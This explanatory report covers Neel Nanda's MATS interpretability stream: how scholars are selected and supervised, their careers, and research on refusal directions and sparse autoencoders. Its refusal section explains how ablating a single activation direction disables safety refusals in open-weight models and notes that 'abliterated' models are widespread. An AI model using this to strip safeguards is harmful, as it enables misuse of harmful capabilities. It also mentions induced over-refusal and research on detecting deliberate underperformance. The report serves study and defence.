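# Neel Nanda's MATS research stream in mechanistic interpretability

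## How does the stream work, and what becomes of its scholars?

MATS is a research fellowship in AI safety, the field concerned with keeping advanced AI systems from causing serious harm. The name originally stood for ML Alignment and Theory Scholars. The programme pairs newer researchers, called scholars, with experienced mentors for about three months of full-time work. The scholars under one mentor or group of mentors make up a stream. For the cohort starting in January 2027, MATS offers $6,400 a month, a computing budget, housing, meals and travel. MATS reports 631 alumni.

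Neel Nanda has run his MATS stream since the winter of 2022-23. He mentors scholars alongside his job leading the mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind. The stream is separate from that team, although several people have moved from one to the other. Nanda studied mathematics at Cambridge, did several research internships and then worked at the AI company Anthropic with Chris Olah, a pioneer of the field. When the podcast AXRP (2023) interviewed him in February 2023, he was doing independent research and producing teaching material for newcomers.

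### What the scholars study

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a trained neural network computes its outputs, by examining and altering its internals. *Mechanistic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2024) compares the work to reverse-engineering a compiled program. The field's working hypothesis is that training produces algorithms a person could follow, even though nothing in training rewards a network for being easy to understand.

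A language model receives text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next token. The numbers it computes along the way are called activations. They carry a lot of information, but Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) point out in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* that people can't understand them as raw lists of numbers.

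Much of the research concerns the residual stream. In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, the residual stream is a running vector of activations at each token position. Every layer reads this vector and adds its output to it. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, describe the smallest such step, in which a single neuron adds one fixed vector multiplied by how active the neuron is.

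Since the residual stream is a sum of vectors, some concepts may plausibly correspond to directions in it. A direction is a vector d, and the dot product of d with the residual stream x measures how far x points that way. Researchers often look for directions with a probe, a simple classifier trained on activations. A typical probe learns weights w and an offset b from labelled examples, computes w·x + b, and classifies a property as present when the result is above zero. In The Inside View's *Neel Nanda on mechanistic interpretability*, an interview from the summer of 2023, Nanda argued for probes that do no computation of their own, because an elaborate classifier might compute the answer itself.

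Even a very accurate probe shows only that the activations contain some information, not that the network uses it. To test whether it does, a researcher changes the internals and observes the output. One method is steering, which replaces an activation x with x + αd, where d is the direction being tested and α is a chosen strength. If the behaviour changes as predicted, and an equally large push in a random direction has no similar effect, the direction probably plays a causal role.

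Nanda's early work on modular addition has a clean example of such a test. He studied a one-layer transformer trained to add numbers modulo 113, as if on a clock with 113 hours, and found that it represented the numbers as rotations around a circle. He then deleted the network's ability to use rotations, left everything else in place and measured the error on the training questions. Early in training the deletion made almost no difference, because the network still depended on memorised answers. Later the intact network still answered the training questions almost perfectly, but the same deletion pushed the error above the level of random guessing, because the network now relied on the rotations.

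### From 2022 to 2027

The winter 2022-23 cohort spent six weeks online and two months in Berkeley, according to MATS's *Winter 2023* page. Nanda was a new mentor in a field that he estimated had 30 to 50 people in 2023. By that summer he was mentoring nine scholars at once in his evenings. He told The Inside View that projects seemed to produce good research with about two hours of his time each per week, and that mentoring had taught him how to lead a team.

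In 2023, scholars across the programme normally did a month of online training. According to *SERI MATS*, a trainee's account that uses the fellowship's earlier name, each mentor chose a handful of people for it. By the following winter, MATS had replaced the training phase with discussion groups for everyone except Nanda's scholars. In *MATS Winter 2023-24 Retrospective*, Drew, Kidd and Vaughan (2024) report that 30 people in his training phase spent three weeks watching him do research live, attending lectures, reading the field's main papers in groups and programming in pairs. One discussion topic was whether mechanistic interpretability is useful at all. A two-week research sprint followed, and 10 of the 30 went on to the research phase in Berkeley, where the pairs continued their sprint projects. Another 14 people audited the training, knowing that they could not advance.

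That is still roughly the design, though Nanda now calls the online stage the exploration phase, and his applications open earlier than other mentors' to make room for it. For summer 2026, *Neel Nanda's MATS Summer 2026 Applications Open!* (Ha, 2025) lists a deadline of 23 December 2025, an exploration phase from 2 February to 6 March for about 32 people, and a research phase from 1 June to 21 August for about eight. MATS has grown much faster than the stream, from 63 scholars in winter 2023-24 to 120 in summer 2026 according to its *Summer 2026* page, so Nanda's share of places has fallen from about one in six to about one in fifteen. MATS also added an autumn cohort in 2026 and now runs three a year.

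Whether the stream is taking scholars for 2027 is unconfirmed. MATS lists Nanda's page among the streams for its Winter 2027 cohort, and the page describes him as "excited to take on even more", but it gives no dates. General applications for that cohort closed on 6 September 2026, and MATS planned to send final offers by mid-November. If the stream followed the previous year's pattern, a January group would have needed an exploration phase in September and October, but neither Nanda's page nor the cohort's lists one. Arthur Conmy, a former scholar who is now a mentor, still offers to interview people from Nanda's sprint whom Nanda cannot take. This is weak evidence of a new sprint, because Conmy's entry for summer 2026 had the same sentence. If Nanda repeats last year's timetable, applications for summer 2027 will close in late December 2026.

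### Getting in

In August 2025 Nanda invited applications for the research phase of January to March 2026, and he set out the procedure in unusual detail.

1. Each applicant picks a problem in mechanistic interpretability and works on it for about 12 hours, with a limit of 20. Up to two further hours may go on an executive summary.
2. About 32 applicants enter a paid, five-week exploration phase online. For the first three weeks they work part-time, teaching themselves, reading papers, going to talks and trying projects of a few days with one another.
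3. For the last two weeks they work full-time in pairs on a research sprint.
4. About eight people, chosen largely on the sprint, go to Berkeley for the 12-week research phase, in which each pair writes a paper. Many then take an extension of three to twelve months to finish it or to start another.

The application task has grown a little. In winter 2023-24 Nanda asked for about ten hours, with a limit of 16.

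Nanda says the ideal write-up teaches him something he did not know. In it, the applicant states a hypothesis about a model, gathers evidence for and against it, and explains the result clearly. In an earlier list of criteria, on MATS's *AI Interpretability* page, he values running experiments over reading about them, and scepticism towards one's own results. He prefers a small claim with rigorous support to a fascinating one that the evidence does not fully support. He gives little weight to enthusiasm, because applicants can easily fake it. He also admits to favouring people who share his taste in research questions, but advises against trying to guess it.

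Nanda sets such a long task because he considers credentials a poor guide to research ability and a day or two of real research a better one, though he calls the result very noisy. The stream's intake partly fits this view, since five of the eight scholars in the MATS 8.0 cohort had almost no experience of mechanistic interpretability, and past scholars have ranged from undergraduates to professors. Nanda encourages applicants to use language models for code and prose because he wants to see how well they work with the tools they would actually have, but he rejects write-ups that read like careless machine output. In its general application, by contrast, MATS forbids applicants to write any part with a language model unless a particular test allows it.

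The drawbacks fall mainly on people who are not selected. Applying takes at least 12 hours, and about three quarters of those who reach the exploration phase go no further. Nanda acknowledges that some find the competition very stressful. He describes the phase as unstructured, with more than 30 participants and only one of him, and says that this suits some people and not others. Most events take place between 5pm and 8pm British time, which is bad for anyone in Asia, and people with full-time jobs may struggle to find the hours.

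He has tried to make the five weeks worthwhile even for participants who don't advance. By his figures, the median participant rates them as 1.5 to 2.5 times as valuable as what they would otherwise have done. In MATS 8.0, five people who didn't reach the research phase found other mentors in the programme, and he helped eight to ten write papers from their sprint projects. Jay Bailey, who trained with him in winter 2022-23 and did not advance, told Drew and colleagues that the stream was demanding but had helped him decide whether to stay in the field. MATS chose that testimonial for its own report, so it is weak evidence of how the typical rejected participant feels.

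### Supervision

During the research phase, Nanda meets each pair for an hour and a half a week and answers some questions on Slack. The meetings take less time than the two hours of weekly mentor contact reported by the median scholar across MATS in winter 2023-24, when the average was three hours. Nanda expects people to work independently. Past scholars have told him that he is good at generating ideas and finding holes in results, that he cares about their projects, and that his feedback can be blunt.

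Nanda justifies this light supervision by arguing that coding and running experiments take up most of the hours in research, and that a capable newcomer can do both. The scarcer skill is what he calls research taste, meaning judgement about which problem to choose, when to abandon it, which experiment would separate two explanations and when the evidence is strong enough. People develop this judgement slowly, because it may take months to discover that a problem was a bad choice, but using it takes very little time. An experienced supervisor can therefore give a pair the benefit of several years' judgement in one meeting, and the pair can spend the rest of the week acting on it while they develop their own.

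MATS asked its winter 2023-24 scholars to rate themselves out of ten at the beginning and end of the programme. Their average ratings rose by 1.93 points for breadth of knowledge, 1.53 for technical depth and 1.35 for research taste. This order fits Nanda's account, but it is limited evidence because the gaps are small, the scholars rated themselves, and most of them had other mentors.

### What becomes of the scholars

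Nanda said that by August 2025 he had mentored 50 junior researchers in three years, and he counted more than 30 MATS papers and 15 papers at top conferences. He said all his recent scholars had published their research-phase work as joint first authors at one of the three leading machine learning conferences. Seven alumni were doing interpretability research at the companies that build the most capable AI models, and two led research teams at the UK government's AI Security Institute. In 2026 MATS said he had worked with about 60 scholars.

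Arthur Conmy is the best-known example. He had worked at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, and had already written an interpretability paper when he joined the stream in summer 2023. He then went to DeepMind, where by August 2025 he led the Applied Interpretability team under Nanda. MATS's *Arthur Conmy* page now lists him at Anthropic, and he still mentors his own stream.

Joseph Bloom took part in the stream in winter 2023-24. He has maintained TransformerLens, a software package for examining language models, and wrote another package for working with sparse autoencoders, which are meant to break a model's activations into meaningful parts. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, January 2025) lists him at Decode Research. He is now Head of Model Transparency at the AI Security Institute, according to MATS's *Advance your career in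 AI alignment & security* page. His team there has published on detecting models that deliberately underperform in tests.

Wes Gurnee belonged to the first cohort. According to MATS's page about him, he then finished a doctorate at MIT, partly in collaboration with later MATS scholars, and joined Anthropic's interpretability team.

Many of Nanda's former scholars have joined his own team at DeepMind. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* announced the team's turn towards pragmatic interpretability in December 2025, and four of its eight authors were former scholars of his: Conmy, Josh Engels, Bilal Chughtai and Callum McDougall. This is good evidence that Nanda rates the people he has trained, but weaker evidence about the training itself, because he had also selected them for the stream before he hired them.

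Nearly all the figures come from Nanda or MATS, and both want applicants. The outside check available is ML Anthology, an index of machine learning papers, whose *Nanda, Neel* page lists 46 publications, several of them from ICLR 2026, a leading conference. The list mixes stream papers with his other work, so it makes his count of 30 plausible but doesn't confirm it.

Even an exact count of the papers would not show how many of them are right. In one of the earliest from his MATS mentoring, Nanda and Chughtai studied how small networks learn the mathematics of groups. In the 2023 interview, Nanda said that later research might have shown their account of the networks' algorithm to be wrong, and that he had not yet looked into it.

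It is hard to know what these people would have done without the stream. Anyone who can produce a new result in 12 hours and then outperform three quarters of a strong field in a sprint has good prospects without it. Conmy and Engels both had interpretability papers before they arrived. Across MATS in winter 2023-24, 24% of scholars said they would otherwise have done alignment research on their own, and 13% said they would have done it with another mentor. The people who narrowly missed a place after the sprint would be a fair comparison group, but neither Nanda nor MATS reports their careers alongside those of the scholars who advanced. Even then, the comparison would probably understate the stream's effect, because Nanda helps some of the people who missed a place to publish, and others find mentors elsewhere in MATS.

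MATS reports that 75% of its pre-2026 alumni across all streams work in AI safety or security, which gives a rough benchmark for Nanda's stream. The results for its winter 2023-24 cohort are less encouraging. Mentors judged that 23 of the 56 scholars they assessed could get a job offer from a laboratory's safety team within a year. MATS followed up 18 scholars from the cohort's extension phase about five months after it ended. It found no clear case of a scholar who had planned to join a frontier laboratory and had done so, and three of the 18 had no work or funding. Nanda's figure of seven interpretability researchers at frontier laboratories out of about 50 looks strong by comparison, though it had three years to grow and the survey was small.

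His total may also depend on a few people. In the comments on *MATS Summer 2023 Postmortem*, someone replying on behalf of the programme said it was plausible that one to five scholars account for most of a cohort's impact, but that nobody can judge this until 3 to 12 months afterwards. If that is right, averages describe the stream badly, and one scholar like Conmy or Bloom could justify a cohort even if nobody else in it stayed in the field.

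Not everyone considers a job at a frontier laboratory a success. A commenter on the *MATS Winter 2023-24 Retrospective* asked whether training staff for the companies that scale up AI was the most useful thing such a programme could do. The response was that money and status might draw some scholars, but that the great majority cared mainly about reducing the risks of AI. This addresses the scholars' motives but leaves open whether a good interpretability researcher does more for safety inside a laboratory or outside one. How far the seven alumni count as successes depends on that question.

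At the end of MATS's winter 2023-24 programme, 52% of scholars' presentations were on interpretability, including 37% on mechanistic interpretability. The summer before, according to MATS's *Summer 2023* page, mechanistic interpretability had made up about a fifth of projects. Drew and colleagues judged the winter share too large. With about 60 scholars in a field of perhaps 500 technical researchers, MATS could change the balance of the whole field through its choice of mentors, so they planned to support less mechanistic interpretability and more work on evaluations, oversight and control. MATS later reported that it had done so. Nanda kept his stream, but from mid-2024 he grew more pessimistic about fully reverse-engineering networks, and he now encourages scholars to use simpler methods, such as reading a model's written reasoning, when those are enough.

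## Is refusal in language models controlled by a single direction?

Developers train chat models to refuse harmful requests, and the best-known research from Nanda's stream examines what happens inside a model when it refuses. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso et al., 2024) studied 13 open-weight chat models, whose parameters anyone can download, and found in each a direction that could switch refusal off or on. Later research supports the finding that one direction can have this effect in many models, but contradicts the stronger reading that each model has only one such direction. The method also fails in at least one newer model.

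### How the project arose

Andy Arditi and Oscar Obeso began studying refusal in SPAR, another mentorship programme for AI safety research, under Nina Rimsky. The work then moved to Nanda's stream in the winter 2023-24 cohort, with Wes Gurnee as co-supervisor. Aaquib Syed ran some of the first experiments.

The team's April 2024 post, *Refusal in LLMs is mediated by a single direction*, says that they first tried to find the refusal circuit, the neurons and attention heads that together make a model refuse. Standard methods gave them a rough outline of the circuit but little insight. They then turned to a simpler hypothesis, that many kinds of harmful request produce the same intermediate signal and that the model refuses once this signal is present. If this were true, erasing the signal should stop refusals, and inserting it should make the model refuse harmless requests.

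Nanda evidently wrote a later comment under the post describing this as a fallback idea of Arditi's. He had not expected much of the paper because he thought it was standard wisdom that most concepts correspond to single directions. It became his most cited MATS paper, with more than 400 citations when he wrote the comment.

### Finding and removing the direction

The team ran each model on a set of harmful requests and a set of harmless ones, and recorded the residual stream near the end of the prompt, just before the reply begins. They then subtracted one average from the other:

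r = mean(harmful) − mean(harmless)

Anything that both sets have in common, such as being instructions in English, roughly cancels out, leaving the average difference between the sets. Each layer gives a different candidate for r, so the team tested the candidates on held-out prompts. They kept one that suppressed refusal when they removed it, caused refusal when they added it, and had little effect on the model's other behaviour.

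They removed a direction using directional ablation. They scaled the direction to length one, giving r̂, and replaced each activation x with x − (r̂·x)r̂, which subtracts the part of x that lies along r̂.

Suppose activations had only three numbers and averaged (3, 4, 2) on harmful requests and (0, 0, 2) on harmless ones. Then r = (3, 4, 0), which has length 5, so r̂ = (0.6, 0.8, 0). Take an activation x = (5, 5, 2) from a new harmful request. Its dot product with r̂ is 3 + 4 = 7, and 7r̂ = (4.2, 5.6, 0), so ablation leaves (0.8, −0.6, 2). The new vector has a dot product of zero with r̂, and the part of x at right angles to r, including the third number, is unchanged.

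The harmless average in this example has a dot product of zero with r̂, so ablation does not change it. Real models are similar. Arditi wrote in a reply under the post (*All of Andy Arditi's Comments + Replies*) that most harmless prompts have almost no component along the refusal direction, while harmful prompts have a large one. This helps explain why ablation can suppress refusal and leave ordinary conversation mostly intact.

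### The two causal tests

For the removal test, the team used 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench, a public test set covering ten categories such as fraud and malware. They ablated the direction at every layer and token position so that no later part of the network could restore it. They counted a reply as a refusal if it contained a stock phrase such as "I'm sorry". A model might stop apologising and still give no harmful help, so the team also used a separate classifier to check whether each reply was safe.

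Ablation suppressed refusal in all 13 models, which ranged from 1.8 billion to 72 billion parameters. Llama-3 8B refused 95% of the harmful requests before ablation and 1% after it.

The team also tested the reverse by adding the direction, at its average strength on harmful requests, while models responded to 128 harmless ones. The models began to refuse. For example, Gemma 7B refused to list five books about machine learning on the grounds that doing so would be unethical.

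The team considered this second result unsurprising. Andy Zou and colleagues had already extracted a harmfulness direction in 2023, and adding it had raised refusals of harmless prompts by eight percentage points in one model. The original post did not cite them. Zou objected that his team had also suppressed refusal, in a public demonstration that reversed the sign of the direction. Arditi denied duplicating the work but accepted that the missing citation was his team's fault, and they added a section on earlier research. The main contribution of Arditi's team was to show how reliably removing the direction suppresses refusal of open-ended requests across many models. Rimsky's earlier steering experiments had changed multiple-choice answers but had not stopped models from refusing in free text.

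Ablation did little damage to general ability. Nearly all the models scored about as well as before on MMLU, ARC and GSM8K, which test knowledge, science and school mathematics. But scores fell consistently on TruthfulQA, which asks about conspiracy theories, stereotypes and misinformation, subjects close to those that models learn to refuse.

Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, measured the same side effect in newer models. Ablation lowered Gemma 2 9B's TruthfulQA score from 61.1 to 52.8, and Llama 3 8B's from 52.8 to 48.7. They also used a different method to find directions that suppressed refusal about as well and reduced this loss by 40% on average. The difference between the averages therefore probably contains something besides refusal.

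### What "mediated by a single direction" means

The claim is that, in the models tested, refusal causally depends on a signal along one direction across a wide range of harmful requests. Removing the signal makes the models mostly comply, and adding enough of it makes them refuse even harmless requests.

But the two tests cannot show that the direction is the only one. If a process has several necessary steps, blocking any one of them will stop it, so another direction could pass the same tests.

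The team called it the refusal direction for convenience but made no claim about what it represents. They said it might stand for harm, danger or something with no clear human meaning. They did not know how the model computes it from a request or how later layers turn it into a refusal, and they were unsure whether the pattern would hold in future models.

They guessed that the circuit search had stalled because refusal arises entirely in fine-tuning, the training that turns a text predictor into a chat model. But Connor Kissane, Robert Krzyzanowski, Arthur Conmy and Nanda later found, in 2024, that models already refuse a substantial share of harmful requests before fine-tuning.

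### Is there only one direction?

Wollschläger and colleagues searched for refusal directions by optimisation. They started from a random vector and adjusted it until removing it made the model answer harmful requests without changing its replies to harmless ones, and adding it made the model refuse harmless requests.

They then extended the search from single vectors to cones. Given perpendicular vectors b₁ to bₙ, the cone contains every combination λ₁b₁ + … + λₙbₙ in which no λ is negative. If refusal had only one direction, no cone with more than one dimension should work. In every model they tested, from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families, they found cones of up to five dimensions whose directions control refusal. But as the dimension rose, more of the sampled directions worked badly.

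Perpendicular vectors may still belong to one mechanism, because the network can mix them in later layers. When Wollschläger and colleagues ablated one of two perpendicular refusal directions, the other also weakened in later layers. So they looked for directions that leave each other's strength unchanged at every layer, and found several. Each new direction suppressed refusal less well than the last. In Gemma 2 2B, removing four or more together suppressed refusal better than removing the original difference-of-averages direction.

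This is good evidence against a unique direction, but weaker evidence that the model normally uses several separate mechanisms, because optimisation may find a vector that disrupts refusal even if the model never relies on it. The team partly addressed this by showing that specially constructed text added to a prompt could weaken one of the independent directions. However, they trained all the directions on the same target replies, which they had produced with the original direction. They acknowledge that shared targets may have kept them from finding fully distinct mechanisms.

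The directions also differ with the reason for refusing. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) computed one direction for each of 11 sets of prompts, including harmful requests, incomplete questions and tasks beyond the model's abilities. Typical cosine similarities between the directions were 0.4 to 0.6, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular. Adding any of them made the model refuse more of both harmful and harmless requests, but the style of the refusals depended on which direction was added. For instance, one made the model stress that it was not human, while another produced short expressions of confusion.

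Joad and colleagues' main comparison steers models so strongly that they refuse nearly everything, so some of the similarity is inevitable. Their results from removing directions are more informative. Removing a direction computed from a single category reversed between 0% and 73.5% of refusals, depending on the model and category, but removing one computed from a mixture of all 11 reversed 87.1% in Qwen, 69.5% in Llama 3 and 81.1% in Gemma 2. This is evidence that the categories share a large component. The single-category figures deserve some caution. Joad and colleagues also write that removing the main safety direction made safety refusals collapse, but in this comparison it reversed at most 14.1%.

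*A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) likewise reports that refusals for lack of knowledge and refusals for safety share a dominant direction. Directions that researchers extract from safety refusals transfer better to knowledge-based refusals than vice versa.

### What does the direction represent?

*LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) presents evidence that models represent whether a request is harmful separately from whether to refuse it. The paper compared activations at two positions in the prompt. At the last token of the user's request, activations grouped by whether the request was harmful, even when the model wrongly refused or complied. At the end of the full prompt, after the formatting that marks the start of the reply, they grouped by whether the model was going to refuse.

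To test the effects of the harmfulness and refusal directions separately, Zhao and colleagues added a question to harmless requests, asking whether the request could cause harm. The model had to answer "Certainly" or "No". Steering along the harmfulness direction changed its answer to "Certainly". Steering along the refusal direction usually left the answer at "No", although it makes a model refuse the same request without the question. They also found that some jailbreaks, prompts written to get around a model's safety training, weaken the refusal signal while the harmfulness signal stays strong.

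The direction Arditi's team found probably has more to do with deciding to refuse than with judging whether a request is harmful, even though they computed it from harmful and harmless requests.

A model's persona can also affect whether it refuses, alongside its judgement of harm. *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models* (2026) describes a direction for a compliant persona that suppresses refusal. Its cosine similarity with the refusal direction is only −0.18 in a Llama model and −0.28 in a Qwen model. If the persona simply cancelled the refusal signal, the similarity would be close to −1, so the persona probably acts earlier in the computation.

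### Why one direction, and where the method fails

*Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* (Labunets, 2026) suggests that refusal is so concentrated because refusals in the training data often begin with the same words. For a refusal whose first token is t, the gradient at the last layer is Wp − w_t, where w_t is the output vector for that token and Wp is the average of all tokens' output vectors, weighted by the model's predicted probabilities. Training moves activations against the gradient, and so towards w_t. If almost every refusal starts with "I'm sorry", almost all the examples push activations in the same direction.

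Labunets measures this concentration with the stable rank, which is roughly the number of directions that account for most of a matrix's size. For the matrix of first tokens, it equals one divided by the share of the most common token, so it is 1.25 if 80% of refusals begin with the same token and 10 if ten first tokens are equally common. Models fine-tuned on refusals with more varied openings were harder to change by ablation. This suggests that the single direction is partly a product of repetitive training data, though all the experiments used one small model with about a billion parameters.

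The clearest counterexample is GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI that writes out its reasoning before it answers. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) reports three attempts to find a refusal direction in it. A direction from the end of the prompt turned only 4% of refusals into coherent answers, and one from the last token of the reasoning turned none. A third, averaged over the whole reasoning, stopped refusal in 88% of cases, but only by making the output incoherent. The simple method that worked on all 13 models in 2024 therefore fails here, though an optimised search like Wollschläger's might still find a direction that works.

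Whether a direction suppresses refusal also depends on the language of the prompts used to compute it. Earlier research found that directions computed from German, Chinese or Thai prompts suppress refusal in other languages too. *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* (2026) reports that a direction from English also transfers well, but directions from Bashkir and Tajik have no measurable effect, even in their own language. Safety training has had little effect in these two languages, so the prompts probably contain little refusal signal to extract.

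The original claim is right that in many chat models, one easily computed direction has a large causal effect on whether the model refuses. It is wrong if "a single direction" means that no other direction has this effect, or that every kind of refusal and every model works this way.

### What it meant for open-weight models

The 2024 result showed that safety training may leave a model's harmful abilities in place behind a refusal mechanism that is easy to disable. Anyone who has a model's weights can change its internals, so developers cannot count on refusals to prevent misuse once they have released the weights or someone has stolen them. People who can only send prompts to a company's model cannot edit its activations.

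Arditi's team argued that publishing added no new risk, because people could already undo safety training cheaply with further training. Nanda later wrote that he had underestimated the demand. He counted about 5,000 models on the sharing site Hugging Face with "abliterated" in their names, a term for an adaptation of the technique. Three had more than 100,000 downloads. He still thinks open models without safeguards would have been available anyway, and that the paper's effect on research outweighs its other effects. His first point is plausible, but the download figures suggest that making a known attack easier can matter.

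The same research has also suggested defences. *HARC* (2026) describes a fine-tuning method that ties the harmfulness and refusal directions together, and reports a better balance of robustness, ability and usability than six other methods. Zhao and colleagues built a detector from the model's own harmfulness signal. On harmful prompts that used persuasion against a Qwen2 model, the detector was right 75% of the time, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3, a model trained to detect harmful content. The signal also persisted after further training that taught models to accept harmful requests. A company could use such a detector on a model it runs, but someone who has downloaded the weights can run the model without it.

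## What did the sparse autoencoder studies find, and why did Nanda lower his expectations?

The refusal research used labelled examples of a known concept, whereas sparse autoencoders (SAEs) need no labels. An SAE rewrites an activation as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary, and researchers hope that each direction has one meaning. Nanda's scholars and his DeepMind team both worked on SAEs in 2024, when many researchers hoped the dictionary would list the concepts a model really uses. The stream's own tests were a large part of why Nanda lowered his expectations.

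### Why single neurons are hard to interpret

A single neuron often responds to several unrelated concepts, as Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) point out in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*. This made it hard to explain networks neuron by neuron, as researchers had first hoped to do.

The usual explanation is the superposition hypothesis, which Nelson Elhage and colleagues at Anthropic explored in small networks in 2022. According to this hypothesis, a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept a direction and letting the directions overlap. For example, two numbers can represent only two concepts if the directions must be perpendicular, but three if the directions are 120 degrees apart. When only concept A is active, with strength 1, its dot product with the directions for B and C is −0.5, and a neuron that sets negative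 inputs to zero correctly gives zero for both. If A and B are active together, the result for each is only 0.5. The scheme therefore works as long as few concepts are active at once. It also makes the individual numbers hard to interpret, because each one depends on at least two concepts.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

An SAE is a small network with two parts. The encoder turns an activation x into a list of latents f, and the decoder turns the latents back into an approximation x̂:

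f = ReLU(W_enc·x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec·f + b_dec

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, which switches a latent off. Each latent has its own direction, stored as a column of W_dec. Training adjusts the weights to reduce a loss, which Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, give in its original form:

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + fₘ)

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second penalises active latents, with a weight set by λ. The largest SAE that Leask and colleagues trained on GPT-2 Small uses 98,304 latents to represent activations of 768 numbers. On an average token, about 44 of the latents are active.

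Suppose x = (3, 4), λ = 0.1, and three latents have the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). Setting the first two latents to 3 and 4 reconstructs x exactly, with a penalty of 0.1 × 7 = 0.7. Setting only the third latent, to 5, also reconstructs x exactly, but the penalty is only 0.5. Lowering that latent to 4.95 raises the squared error to 0.0025 but cuts the penalty to 0.495, which reduces the total loss to 0.4975.

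This small example shows two of the method's faults. The penalty makes latents weaker than they should be. Also, if (1, 0) meant "blue" and (0, 1) meant "square", training would favor a single "blue square" latent over separate latents for the two concepts.

A researcher or a language model has to work out what each latent means from the texts on which it is most active, because training does not label the latents.

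Early results were encouraging. In a 2024 progress update from the DeepMind team, Conmy and Nanda found a latent for anger in GPT-2 XL. For the same damage to the model, steering with this latent produced angry text more effectively than an existing vector made from the words "Anger" and "Calm". In a similar attempt with weddings, the latents that were obviously about weddings steered worse than the original vector. According to the same update, the team had no good way to compare two SAEs except by slow manual inspection.

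### What the scholars built

Some scholars applied the method to new parts of the transformer. Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs on the output of attention layers, which move information between tokens, and used them to study the role of individual attention heads in GPT-2. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, trained transcoders, which predict a layer's output from its input, whereas an SAE reconstructs the activations it receives. A transcoder can therefore stand in for the layer when a researcher traces a computation from one latent to the next.

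Others improved the SAE itself. One popular design, TopK, drops the penalty and keeps only the k most active latents on each token. Dropping the penalty avoids weakening the active latents, but TopK uses as many latents on an uninformative token as on a complicated one. Bussmann, Leask and Nanda (2024), in *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders*, applied the limit to a whole batch instead. With n tokens in the batch, their SAE keeps the n × k largest values across the batch, so the number of latents can vary by token. Some tokens used a single latent and others more than 80. After training, the SAE keeps values above a fixed threshold instead.

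BatchTopK reconstructed activations more accurately than TopK in both GPT-2 Small and Gemma 2 2B. On Gemma, it also had lower reconstruction error than JumpReLU, a design that learns a threshold for each latent, at every sparsity tested. But when the reconstructions were put back into the model, BatchTopK's harmed the model's predictions less than JumpReLU's only at the sparsest setting. Bussmann and colleagues did not test whether people could interpret the latents.

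Their next design addressed a fault called feature absorption. In a small SAE trained on a model of children's stories, one latent was active on "she", "girl" and female names such as Lily. In a larger SAE, a new latent appeared for "Lily" alone, and the general latent stopped responding to that name. This leaves one fewer latent active, which lowers the sparsity penalty, but anyone who relied on the general latent would wrongly conclude that the model doesn't treat Lily as a female name. Larger SAEs give more opportunities for absorption.

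In *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025) prevent most of it by nesting dictionaries inside one another, like Russian dolls. Their main SAE for Gemma 2 2B uses this design.

1. The encoder computes all 65,536 latents once and uses BatchTopK to decide which stay active.
2. The decoder rebuilds the activation from the first 2,048 latents alone.
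3. It does so again from the first 6,144, then 14,336, then 30,720, and finally from all of them.
4. Training minimises the sum of the five squared errors.

If the general latent for female words is among the first 2,048 and does not activate on "Lily", the smallest dictionary has no other latent for the name, and its error rises. The general latent therefore has to keep activating on "Lily", though a later latent can still represent that name specifically.

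To measure absorption, the team checked how often the latent for a word's first letter failed to respond when it should. With about 40 latents active per token, the rate was 0.05 for Matryoshka SAEs and 0.49 for BatchTopK. Matryoshka SAEs took about 50% longer to train and had slightly worse reconstruction, explaining 70% of the variance in the activations instead of 72%. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) notes that the Matryoshka design doesn't guarantee the same useful latents from one training run to the next.

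### Why better reconstruction was not enough

Researchers justified most new SAE designs by showing that they reconstructed activations more accurately with the same number of active latents. Karvonen and colleagues argue that this measure can mislead, because an SAE with unlimited latents, one for every possible activation, would reconstruct everything perfectly with a single active latent but teach researchers nothing about the model.

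A small error is also hard to interpret. In December 2025, Nanda's DeepMind team wrote that relying on this measure had slowed progress in 2024. They didn't know how much error was acceptable, or what a lower error would let anyone do.

SAEBench, a MATS project that Nanda and Samuel Marks supervised, checked whether the measure predicts anything useful. Karvonen and colleagues trained more than 200 SAEs of seven designs and scored them on eight metrics, including absorption, the removal of dangerous knowledge, and how well single latents identify known concepts. The designs often ranked differently from one metric to another. Matryoshka SAEs were mediocre at reconstruction but did best on five of the eight metrics at the usual sparsities. Larger dictionaries improved reconstruction and made individual latents easier to describe, but they also worsened absorption in every design, though only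 slightly in Matryoshka SAEs.

Some of SAEBench's metrics have since turned out to be poor measures. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, found that scores on two metrics of how cleanly latents separate concepts can fall as training proceeds, which would mean that training makes an SAE worse. Matryoshka SAEs had done especially well on both. The absorption result doesn't depend on those two metrics, so it is now the better argument for the Matryoshka design.

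Synthetic data gives more direct evidence, because the researcher chooses the true features and can count how many an SAE finds. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that three of four leading designs recovered only 7–9% of the true features while explaining about 71% of the variance. This shows that an SAE can reconstruct its input well and still miss nearly all the true features, though real activations may have a different structure.

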